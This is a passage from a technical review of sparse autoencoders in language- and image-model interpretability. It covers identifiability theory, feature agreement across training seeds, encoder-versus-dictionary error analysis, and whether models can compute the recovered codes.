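The two steps don't yet fit together. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables. It also places the variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero at once, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. If there were as many dimensions as variables, the result of Spielman and colleagues could supply the second step, but an overcomplete SAE would be unnecessary.

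Two other theories analyse the SAE's own loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* assumes that variables are active independently and that the encoder rows equal the atoms. Its recovery theorem covers the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never has two active variables. The theorem also requires that no two true directions have a positive inner product. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can meet that requirement, so 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 variables.

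The loss in this theory has no sparsity penalty, so an SAE with a ReLU can reach the optimum with the wrong dictionary. Suppose four variables point in the positive and negative directions along the two axes of a plane. Four atoms along the diagonals reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but none of them matches a variable. The paper's claim that the true dictionary is the only optimum therefore fails in this case, unless a constraint such as TopK with k = 1 limits the number of active atoms.

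Outside the sparse limit, the paper's examples of failure concern the codes. In one, three atoms at 120 degrees to each other have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Even with exactly the right atoms, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three atoms cancel when equally active, so better sparse inference would also be wrong, returning 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the encoder differ from the dictionary. They show that in the same sparse limit, the loss becomes a sum of one term per variable, each measuring how well the SAE reconstructs that variable when it is active alone. A nearly optimal SAE must therefore reconstruct each variable well on its own. This is weaker than recovery, since the four diagonal atoms also do it.

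Their result on training is more informative. An SAE with two atoms and k = 1 can fail to learn two orthogonal, equally common variables that never occur together. If the first encoder row scores higher than the second on both variables, the second atom is never active and receives no gradient. The first atom settles between the two variables, and if its row scores them equally, half of the squared length stays unexplained. Small changes to the encoder don't help, so training can stay there permanently. The data determine the right dictionary here, so the failure comes entirely from the optimisation. This example also explains why restarting inactive atoms during training can help.

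Tang and colleagues also call this feature absorption, but it differs from the case of p and c. Here one atom responds to two variables because training stopped at a suboptimal solution, and a better optimiser would separate them. With p and c, even the best solution contains the wrong atom.

### Neighbouring activations

Sparse coding also treats activations as unrelated. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes this for image models, which produce one activation per image patch. Minimising the usual loss amounts to finding the most probable codes under Gaussian noise and a prior in which each patch's features are independent of those in other patches. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, even though neighbouring patches often show the same object.

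The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a part that varies smoothly between neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. On artificial data, it recovered the concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, but the data came from the same model of smooth and local parts that Spatial-SAE assumes, which favours the method. On the image model DINOv2, Spatial-SAE's features also matched concepts better, though reconstruction was somewhat worse.

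Dependence between neighbouring patches could help to fix a dictionary when sparsity doesn't. If two variables appear together in one patch but extend over different regions, that difference can be used to separate them. This doesn't work for variables that always cover exactly the same patches.

The L1 penalty involves a similar assumption within each activation. It sums a separate term for each coefficient, so the corresponding prior treats the features as independent, which is false for p and c.

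### Which assumptions language breaks

Sample size may be the smallest obstacle to identifying a language model's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activations, which is more than the estimates for the random models of Spielman and of Arora call for, although the constants in those estimates are unknown. Some theorems require samples from every possible support, which would be too many to collect, but Garfinkle and Hillar showed that this requirement is unnecessary.

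The assumptions about which variables occur together look much less safe. In language, one variable often implies another. "Monday" implies "day of the week", and a word in French implies "French". If a model represents both the specific and the general variable, the specific one may never occur alone, as with c and p. Other variables exclude each other, and topics make groups of variables active together. Each of these patterns conflicts with the assumption that supports are independent.

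Both algorithms' guarantees also assume that coefficients are positive and negative equally often or average to zero, whereas SAE coefficients are never negative. Arora and colleagues require every active coefficient to exceed a minimum size, which excludes faint activations. They say that most of their conditions can be relaxed if fewer atoms are active, but their limit on active atoms is already low. The SAE theories avoid some of these conditions by assuming about one active variable per activation, but a passage of text surely involves more.

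These violations needn't affect all features equally. A general variable such as "noun" occurs with so many others that its supports may well isolate it. A specific variable always occurs with its general ones, so the data are less likely to fix its direction. In the example with p and c, the atom for p has the right direction but is inactive on 30 of the 100 activations that contain p. The atom meant for c is active at the right times, but its direction is 45 degrees away from c.

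## Whether separate training runs find the same features

We don't know a language model's true variables, so we can't check an SAE's atoms against them. We can instead train the SAE several times from different random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the data determine the dictionary and training finds it, runs with different seeds should learn the same atoms, though possibly in a different order.

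Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on all the data and another trained on a random part of it converge to the same features, given enough data and three conditions. The two must minimise the same objective, training must approach the optimum, and every optimum must have the same features up to order. When runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The size of the disagreement does set a minimum error, because if matched atoms from two runs are 45 degrees apart, at least one of them is 22.5 degrees or more from the true direction.

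To compare two runs, researchers first pair up their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores. One averages each atom's similarity to its closest counterpart in the other run, and another counts the atoms for which that similarity is above 0.7. The strictest counts a feature as shared only if its atom and its encoder row are both paired with those of the same feature in the other run, with both similarities above 0.7.

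Very different sets of matches can have the same average cosine similarity. If the average is 0.82, every atom could be 35 degrees from its partner, or 70% of the atoms could match exactly while the rest have a similarity of only 0.4.

### Two studies of Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strict count. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

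Features that appeared in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared in only one run were also clear. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, yet the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

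Song, Muhamed and colleagues were more hopeful in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M's residual stream and averaged the similarity of atoms matched across runs. TopK SAEs averaged 0.82 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Random atoms would score about 0.14 in the Pythia test. Matched atoms with high similarity also tended to have similar descriptions, so the agreement extends to what the features respond to.

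The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Paulo and Belrose's average similarity, taken over atoms and encoder rows, was at most 0.72, so their SAEs agreed less than Song and colleagues' even when measured by an average. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as the number of atoms or the number of active atoms, k, increases. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms on Pythia and reported the setting with the highest agreement, k = 20, which was the smallest value they tried.

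Feature stability can depend heavily on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64 after a billion training tokens, 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. However, Song and colleagues warn that when runs agree closely but reconstruct poorly, k may be too small, so that every run finds the same incomplete set of features.

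The two studies also rank the designs in opposite orders. Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found that the ReLU SAE scored lowest on Pythia, at 0.47. Many of its features were rarely or never active, which lowers the average but may not explain the whole reversal.

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for TopK's high agreement. They prove that if a TopK encoder recovers every k-sparse code exactly from its reconstruction, the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k. Sufficiently varied data then determine the dictionary. But the amortisation-gap theorem shows that these SAEs can't have such an encoder, so only an approximate version of the argument could apply to them.

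Their artificial data show that runs can disagree even when the true atoms are in the dictionary. With 160 learned atoms for 80 true ones, the average similarity was 0.95 between learned and true atoms but only 0.77 between runs. The comparison with the true atoms uses only the best 80 learned atoms, while the comparison between runs also includes the spare ones. Several learned atoms may also match a true atom about equally well.

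In another test, with 16 true atoms in eight dimensions, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 when its atoms were compared with the true ones, and the ReLU SAE scored 0.63. Random atoms would score roughly 0.6 in that test, so the ReLU SAE had recovered almost nothing.

### Building atoms from real activations

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the directions the atoms can take. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) keep each atom close to a weighted average of real activations. They summarise an image model's activations as 32,000 cluster centres and learn how to weight those centres for each atom. A small learned correction lets an atom move slightly away from its average.

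On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. The share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

Some of this agreement may come from how the runs are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts as one of the cluster centres, with no correction. Runs that use the same centres therefore start from identical dictionaries, while ordinary TopK runs start from different random ones. A fairer baseline would be TopK runs that all start from the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem in earlier work, which matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs that had all started from the same seed.

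Fel and colleagues also tested the method on images they made, each containing four objects from a known set. They checked whether a single feature could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs with the correction were right 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of objects in the set.

However, the archetypal dictionary had a coherence of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Some of its atoms are nearly identical, so the codes may be ambiguous even if the dictionary is the same in every run.

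### The same atoms with different codes

Suppose two SAEs both learn the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with k = 2. The first could code the activation (1.4, 1.4) as 1.4 on each of the first two atoms, and the second could code it as 1 on each of the last two. Their dictionaries match and both reconstructions are exact, but the two SAEs have no active feature in common on this activation.

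Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen for any k of at least 2. They construct a dictionary containing such an ambiguous plane. For any continuous encoder that uses this plane, there is another that meets the same limit on reconstruction error but selects different atoms for some inputs. All the atoms in their dictionary lie in k dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that this is typical, but it is still a reason to compare codes as well as atoms.

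The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out this ambiguity but is impractical to check, so Nelson and colleagues use the weaker approximate RIP mentioned earlier, which covers only supports that occur. For any two inputs, every code whose support lies within their combined supports must keep nearly the same length when the dictionary turns it into an activation.

To measure how far a set S is from this ideal, they average the squared deviations from 1 of the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between its atoms. For atoms of length one, this simplifies to

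R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Dᵢ·Dⱼ)², with i and j in S

which is the total squared overlap between an atom and the others in the set, averaged over the atoms. In practice, they use the 2k atoms with the largest scores on one input, because these are likely to overlap badly. With k = 40 and 768 dimensions, random atoms give an R of about 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had 0.18.

A combination can be bad even when the average is low. The RIP constant δ depends on the worst code on a set of atoms, and for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions it is about 0.75.

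### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

1. The approximate RIP holds with δ below 1.
2. For each atom, there are two supports that have only that atom in common, and any two atoms also occur in separate supports that don't overlap.
3. The reconstruction error is below a certain limit on every input.
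4. The coefficients on each support vary enough to fill a region of k dimensions.
5. The activations have bounded length.
6. The coefficients are the least-squares solution on their support.

The proof extends the earlier argument about intersecting subspaces to two imperfect SAEs. Varied activations with the same support determine a k-dimensional subspace in the first SAE, and if reconstruction error is low, the second SAE must have a subspace close to it. If two subspaces of the first SAE intersect along one atom, the matching subspaces of the second must also intersect along one atom, close to the first SAE's atom. The differences between the two SAEs' atoms and codes shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error.

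While formalising the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, the team found that their original version of the fourth condition was too weak, and corrected it. They also found that the sixth condition and the second half of the second condition are unnecessary.

Real SAEs are far from meeting the third condition. If δ is 0.75 and k is 40, the error must be below about 0.2% of the activation's length, even if the coefficients are as varied as possible. The team's SAEs on Pythia leave 15% to 18% of the squared length unexplained, an error of about 40% of the length. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which runs would agree, but it doesn't guarantee that runs of these SAEs will.

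### Four variants

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, each adding one change to the one before:

- TopK, the baseline
- AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients
- iSAE, which adds R to the training loss as a penalty
- iSAE-ME, which replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps of a learned iterative encoder, similar to LISTA

Each dictionary had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 features active per input. Each artificial activation was an exact sum of 40 atoms from a set of 4,096 random ones. Support overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching atoms between the runs.

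| Design | Artificial data: error | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Atom similarity | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the three changes together raised support overlap from 0.11 to 0.997. The true coefficients could be negative, which put the TopK baseline at a disadvantage because it would have needed two atoms for each variable. The five-step encoder accounted for the rise from 0.487 to 0.997. Orthogonal matching pursuit reached 0.914 with the AbsTopK dictionaries, so the main obstacle had been the one-pass encoder.

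On Pythia, the five-step encoder again had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed least. Two runs shared about 22 of their 40 active features, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. The five-step encoder also had the lowest error and overlap on DINOv2, where iSAE had the highest overlap, at 0.585.

On Pythia, the penalty on R lowered R to 0.11, close to the value for random atoms. It raised the overlap between codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472, but lowered the overlap between the SAEs' own codes. These differences had little effect on sparse probing, where all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

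### Poor training or a poor fit

Nelson and colleagues think the remaining disagreement is largely an optimisation problem. The five-step encoder reconstructs Pythia's activations best, so it seems expressive enough, but separate runs reach different solutions.

Other evidence suggests that training matters. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with training time. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, so it is a poor indicator of whether the features are still changing.

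Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with an optimisation run separately for each input. On real language and image models, this made both atoms and codes more consistent across training runs. More computation during encoding therefore doesn't have to reduce agreement between runs. The five-step encoder may reduce it because it has an extra matrix to learn.

The other possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 atoms. If no dictionary fits well, several may fit equally well, and even perfect training could return a different one each time. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE with six atoms uses one atom per input. The best dictionary spaces the atoms 60 degrees apart, but rotating all six together leaves the error unchanged. On average, matched atoms from two perfectly trained runs would have a similarity of about 0.95,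 but the two runs would use matched atoms on only 75% of inputs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in real SAEs. Features that didn't reappear in other runs tended to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that did, but each run divided those subspaces into features differently. These unstable features also had little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. If this holds generally, differences between runs affect many features but only a small part of what the SAE explains.

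Both explanations are probably partly right. Longer training helps in many settings, but in the experiments on neighbour crowding, agreement at k = 256 stayed near zero however long training lasted. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small for the data. Comparing the losses of runs that disagree could distinguish between the explanations. If the losses are equal but the dictionaries still differ after further training, a poor fit is the more likely cause.

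### Reproducible but wrong

Separate runs of principal component analysis agree almost perfectly. The method has no random starting point, and as long as each component has a different variance, the data determine every axis up to its sign. But the axes are reproducible because the method requires them to be orthogonal and ranks them by variance, and a network's variables need not follow either rule. In the test with known objects, principal component analysis was right 80% to 83% of the time, about the same as TopK SAEs, whose dictionaries varied much more between runs.

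Sparsity can also lead every run to the same wrong feature. In the earlier example of "dog" and "poodle", the sparsest dictionary is wrong, so perfectly trained runs would all learn the same wrong direction for "poodle".

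## Whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the errors

A feature can be wrong because its dictionary atom points in the wrong direction or because its encoder row activates it on the wrong inputs. The difference matters because researchers can replace a bad encoder after training, but they have to train again to fix a bad dictionary.

### Changing one part at a time

To tell whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the errors, researchers hold one fixed and change the other. If a slower solver using the same dictionary recovers the true codes much better than the encoder does, the encoder was causing errors. If the same solver does much better with a different dictionary, the original dictionary was causing errors. On artificial data, researchers can use the true dictionary as the replacement, which also shows whether the codes were recoverable at all.

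The two effects don't add up, because a solver can't correct for bad atoms. Suppose every learned atom has a cosine similarity of c with the true one, and the errors in the atoms point in random directions. The correct support, with strengths in proportion to the true ones, explains at most about c² of an activation's squared length. At c = 0.98 this is 96%, so a good solver has a fair chance of finding the correct support. At c = 0.3 it is 9%, and the solver can reduce the reconstruction error much further by choosing other atoms. A better solver therefore helps only when the dictionary is nearly right, so the encoder may still be bad even if a better solver brings no gain.

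A swap after training also can't undo the effect that the encoder and dictionary had on each other during training. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggested that a weak encoder leads to a worse dictionary. If so, a swap would make the dictionary look at fault even though the encoder caused the problem.

### Dictionaries of random image patches

In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) combined nine ways of making a dictionary with several encoders. They cut small colour photographs into 6-by-6-pixel patches, coded the patches with 1,600 atoms, and trained a linear classifier on the codes to name the object in each photograph.

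At the time, sparse coding was outperforming vector quantisation, a simpler method that uses one atom per patch. Paired with their own encoders, the sparse coding dictionary gave an accuracy of 77.9% and the quantisation dictionary gave 71.4%. When Coates and Ng used the quantisation dictionary with the sparse coding solver, accuracy rose to 78.7%, which showed that sparse coding's advantage had come entirely from its encoder.

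They then filled a dictionary with patches cut at random from the training images, without any learning. With one pass of soft thresholding, this dictionary reached 79.1% on the test set, compared with 78.8% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary. On a second dataset, of toys against cluttered backgrounds, random patches with the sparse coding solver reached 95.0%, compared with 94.1% for the learned dictionary. Atoms of pure noise did worse, so the dictionary still mattered. The encoder also mattered more when labels were scarce. With 30 labelled images per class, the sparse coding solver reached 72.6% with random atoms, while soft thresholding reached only 64.3%.

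Coates and Ng's result does not justify ignoring the dictionary in SAEs, because it measures classification accuracy rather than recovery. They explain the result by saying that the atoms only need to "roughly tile" the space of inputs, so that a few lie near any given patch. Their classifier received 12,800 numbers per image and could weight them freely. Accuracy depends on whether the code as a whole contains the information about a label, whereas recovery requires a single feature to carry it. If an SAE has split "blue" into ten features, one for each shape, a classifier that adds them up still detects blue perfectly, even though no single feature represents blue.

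### Held-out combinations of variables

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* ran the swap on data with known variables, so recovery could be measured. Each activation was a mixture of ten active variables, with strengths between 0 and 1, and there were more variables than dimensions. The first variable occurred only with variables from the first half of the list in training, and only with variables from the second half in the test. An encoder that detects the first variable partly through the variables it occurred with in training will fail this test. A solver that works on each input separately doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training.

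The solver was FISTA, a version of iterative soft thresholding that converges faster by carrying part of each step into the next. The team used it with the true dictionary, with the dictionaries of trained SAEs, and in classical dictionary learning, where FISTA alternates with updates to the atoms. They measured recovery by pairing features with true variables and averaging the correlations between them.

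They repeated the experiment with 50 to 10,000 variables. With the true dictionary, FISTA had a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size, and a classifier trained on its codes was right about 97% of the time on held-out combinations. The paper's conclusion gives the correlation as at least 0.83, probably for a different test, since 0.95 appears among results for familiar combinations and 0.83 in a sentence about held-out ones. Both correlations are far above what any other method achieved on the largest problems.

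Classical dictionary learning worked well up to 500 variables. Its codes gave an accuracy of 0.92 on held-out combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear classifier on the activations themselves. At 10,000 variables, the correlation between its codes and the true codes fell to about 0.3. Here, too, classification could succeed even when the variables were not recovered. At 10,000 variables, the outputs of a linear map trained on the true values had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those values, yet its output for the first variable still ranked a positive example above a negative one 93% of the time.

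The SAEs' codes correlated with the true codes at roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Replacing the encoder with FISTA on the same atoms changed little, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. The paper concludes that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the bottleneck. With 5,000 variables, the learned atoms had an average similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true atoms, so no solver could have done well with them, since even the correct support would have explained at most about 12% of the squared length.

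The solver's sparsity penalty made some difference. The main comparison used a penalty 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs. When the team tried other values, the best raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 variables. Better inference therefore helped, but the correlation was still far below the 0.95 that the true dictionary allows.

### Results that point to the encoder

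In the same paper's smaller experiments, however, the encoder seems to have been the larger problem. With 100 variables, a TopK SAE learned atoms with an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. FISTA on those atoms reached a correlation of about 0.87 on held-out combinations. The SAE's own codes stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, even on familiar combinations with up to 100,000 training examples. These numbers come from separate experiments, so the size of the gain from FISTA is uncertain. A few rounds of dictionary learning starting from the same atoms raised the correlation further, to 0.94. Reaching that level from random atoms took about 50 rounds.

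In another example, with three variables in two dimensions, the team added a layer to the encoder. The encoder then recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but it coded every activation from the held-out pair as one of the training pairs. The extra capacity improved the encoder only on combinations it had been trained on.

Dictionary learning may have failed on the large problems because it had too little data, which is a simpler explanation than the problems being too big for the method. The experiments used 5,000 training activations at every size. With ten active variables per activation, each of 10,000 variables occurs only about five times, which is very little data for estimating its direction. In a separate test with 100 variables, classical dictionary learning had a correlation of about 0.5 when each variable occurred ten times, and 0.98 when each occurred 100 times. Language-model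 SAEs train on hundreds of millions or billions of activations.

More data didn't help the SAEs in the 100-variable test, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. But the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their features on each input, so they were hardly sparse. All the SAEs used the same optimiser settings and might have done better with more tuning. In Choi and colleagues' larger test, an SAE did learn nearly the right atoms.

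The true variables in Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so *Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares methods there by classification accuracy. Averaged over eight text datasets, a classifier was right 95.79% of the time on codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.63% on codes from a TopK SAE and 95.62% on the raw activations. Classical dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on every dataset, but the two differed in both atoms and inference, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. It also shares a weakness with the image experiments, because the raw activations came within 0.2 points of the best score without being split into features.

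### Equal scores from different dictionaries

Valentin and colleagues approached the question by training dictionaries with a different algorithm, a version of K-SVD. K-SVD computes codes with matching pursuit and then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the direction that best explains the remainder. Their version, DB-KSVD, processed 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B in about 8 minutes. They estimate that the original would have needed over 30 days.

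Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAE features. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs on almost every measure and roughly matched newer SAE designs, except that its features were harder to describe automatically. Because such different methods scored about the same, they suggest that both may be close to the theoretical limit for a problem of this size. A Stanford AI Lab blog post suggests the same.

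The inference is weak if good and bad dictionaries get similar scores on the benchmark. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

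The limit of 0.8 still allows an atom that starts at right angles to a true direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, so these dictionaries may have learned a good deal. But their scores differ from those of fully trained dictionaries by a few hundredths, so a tie between two trained methods on such measures is weak evidence of how close either is to a limit.

Valentin and colleagues' own results also count against the suggestion. They tried a variant of DB-KSVD that learns the dictionary in groups, as a Matryoshka SAE does. With 4,096 atoms, the variant improved interpretability and reduced absorption, so plain DB-KSVD had not reached the limit on those measures.

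Their experiment on the image model DINOv2 is a cleaner test because they used matching pursuit for both dictionaries, so only the atoms differed. The table shows the results with 32 active atoms. Probing here means recognising an image class from a single feature.

| Model | Variance explained, SAE atoms | Variance explained, DB-KSVD atoms | Probing, SAE atoms | Probing, DB-KSVD atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
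| DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions | 81.2% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions | 79.4% | 81.7% | 93.2% | 89.3% |

The DB-KSVD atoms reconstruct better, but the SAE atoms match image classes better. Part of the reconstruction difference may come from the solver, since DB-KSVD trained its atoms with matching pursuit and the SAE did not. But the dictionaries clearly aren't equivalent, and each could be improved on the measure where the other does better.

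The two methods could also score similarly because they share an objective, which is to find atoms that reconstruct activations with few active at a time. If the sparsest dictionary merges "dog" into "poodle", both methods can learn that dictionary. Their similar scores would then reflect a limit of the objective rather than a limit on what can be recovered.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong atoms

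*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) investigates when an SAE recovers the true variables and when it merges them. The artificial activations had 64 dimensions and were generated from 256 variables, with about eight active at a time. In some runs, one variable in each chosen pair occurred only when the other did, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". Recovery required every variable to have its own atom, with a similarity of at least 0.95.

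None of the 200 main training runs recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical variable's closest atom had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about a third for random atoms. Doubling the length of training changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs, which used a more common training method and covered every combination of settings, also never recovered the dictionary or merged a pair.

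The true dictionary would have been enough to solve the problem. Non-negative basis pursuit needs about 31 dimensions to recover eight active atoms out of 256, as calculated by the method of Amelunxen and colleagues, and the data had 64. The errors arose because the codes were 10 to 28 times too dense, with an average of at least 75 atoms active on each input, more than the 64 dimensions. That many atoms can reproduce an activation exactly even when none of them matches a variable.

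Plascencia doesn't determine the cause, but the relative sizes of two contributions to the loss suggest one. At the largest penalty tested, the true codes for eight active variables would add about 0.12 to the loss, while leaving 5% of the squared length unexplained would add about 0.47. A one-pass encoder can't return the true codes exactly, even with the true atoms, so it can probably reach a lower loss by activating many atoms and removing the error. If so, the encoder's limits pushed the dictionary away from the true one. Computing the loss of the best one-pass encoder for the true dictionary would test this.

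The runs used only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. An SAE with a fixed limit on active atoms cannot produce such dense codes. Korznikov and colleagues compared four newer designs on artificial data with 3,200 variables in 100 dimensions, with about 20 variables active at a time. When all variables were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. So the atoms can be wrong even when the codes have the right average sparsity.

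The TopK result shows that an SAE can learn the right atoms from data on which a good solver would often get the codes wrong. The data had 100 dimensions, and non-negative basis pursuit would need about 117 to recover a typical code, even with the true dictionary.

When some variables were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the directions and the other designs found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most common variables.

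### Errors that a better solver leaves in place

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the dictionaries of published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, using the same number of active features for each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. They suspect most of this gain came from easy corrections such as undoing shrinkage, since the original reconstructions were about 10% too short.

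They also divided the SAEs' errors into two parts. The linear error is the part that the best linear map can predict from the activation, and the nonlinear error is the rest. In the middle layers, SAEs with more atoms had less linear error, as one would expect if it came from variables missing from the dictionary. The nonlinear error stayed about the same as the SAEs grew. Gradient pursuit also left it almost unchanged, although one might expect an encoder's mistakes to show up there.

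Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error is probably not a sparse sum of directions the SAE hasn't learned yet. They trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The second left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the first, and its features were harder to describe. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions, since adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction restored them roughly in proportion to that part's size. If they are right, some of the error comes from the assumption that activations are sparse sums, rather than from the encoder or the dictionary.

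However, they judged the swap by reconstruction, and a solver can choose quite different features without changing the reconstruction much. Gradient pursuit did tend to choose different features in Google DeepMind's test. The small gain therefore bounds how much of the reconstruction error the encoder causes, but not how many wrong features it activates.

### When a better solver is worth using

The artificial tests are consistent with each other if a better solver helps more when the atoms are better. It achieved little in the 5,000-variable test, where the atoms were poor, but made a large difference for the TopK SAE on 100 variables, where they were good. The artificial test in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* fits this pattern too, since a better solver there made the codes of separate runs agree far more closely. The dictionary therefore has to be right before a better solver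 can help much. But SAEs learn their atoms through the encoder, so better inference during training may help fix the dictionary even where better inference afterwards does nothing.

For a language model, the cause of the errors probably differs from feature to feature. On artificial data, SAEs find only the directions of common variables. If a feature is common and its atom reappears in separate runs, a solver may well correct errors about when the feature is active, especially at low strengths. When a rare feature's atom changes from run to run, at most one of those atoms can be the true direction, and a better solver would only compute more exact coefficients for the wrong ones.

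## Whether the model uses the variables recovered

A solver that finds the right code for every activation could still mislead us about the model, because the model may be unable to compute that code itself. Bricken and colleagues worried for this reason that classical dictionary learning might be "too strong".

### The "too strong" argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard.
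2. A neural network doesn't solve NP-hard problems when it processes an input.
3. A strong method may therefore find variables that the model can't access.
4. An SAE encoder has nearly the same architecture as an MLP layer, so it should recover about as much as the model can.

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard for the worst combinations of dictionary and activation, but where the earlier theorems guarantee recovery, basis pursuit finds the code in polynomial time by linear programming. The classical methods that Bricken and colleagues tried relax the NP-hard problem or search greedily rather than solve it, and a network could in principle do the same. NP-hardness is therefore no reason to think these methods can find codes that a network can't, though the number of steps they take might be.

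O'Neill and colleagues consider a one-pass encoder too restrictive because a language model computes in many steps. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can run an iterative decoder like LISTA. A model could then store variables too densely for an SAE encoder to separate and still read them over several layers. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

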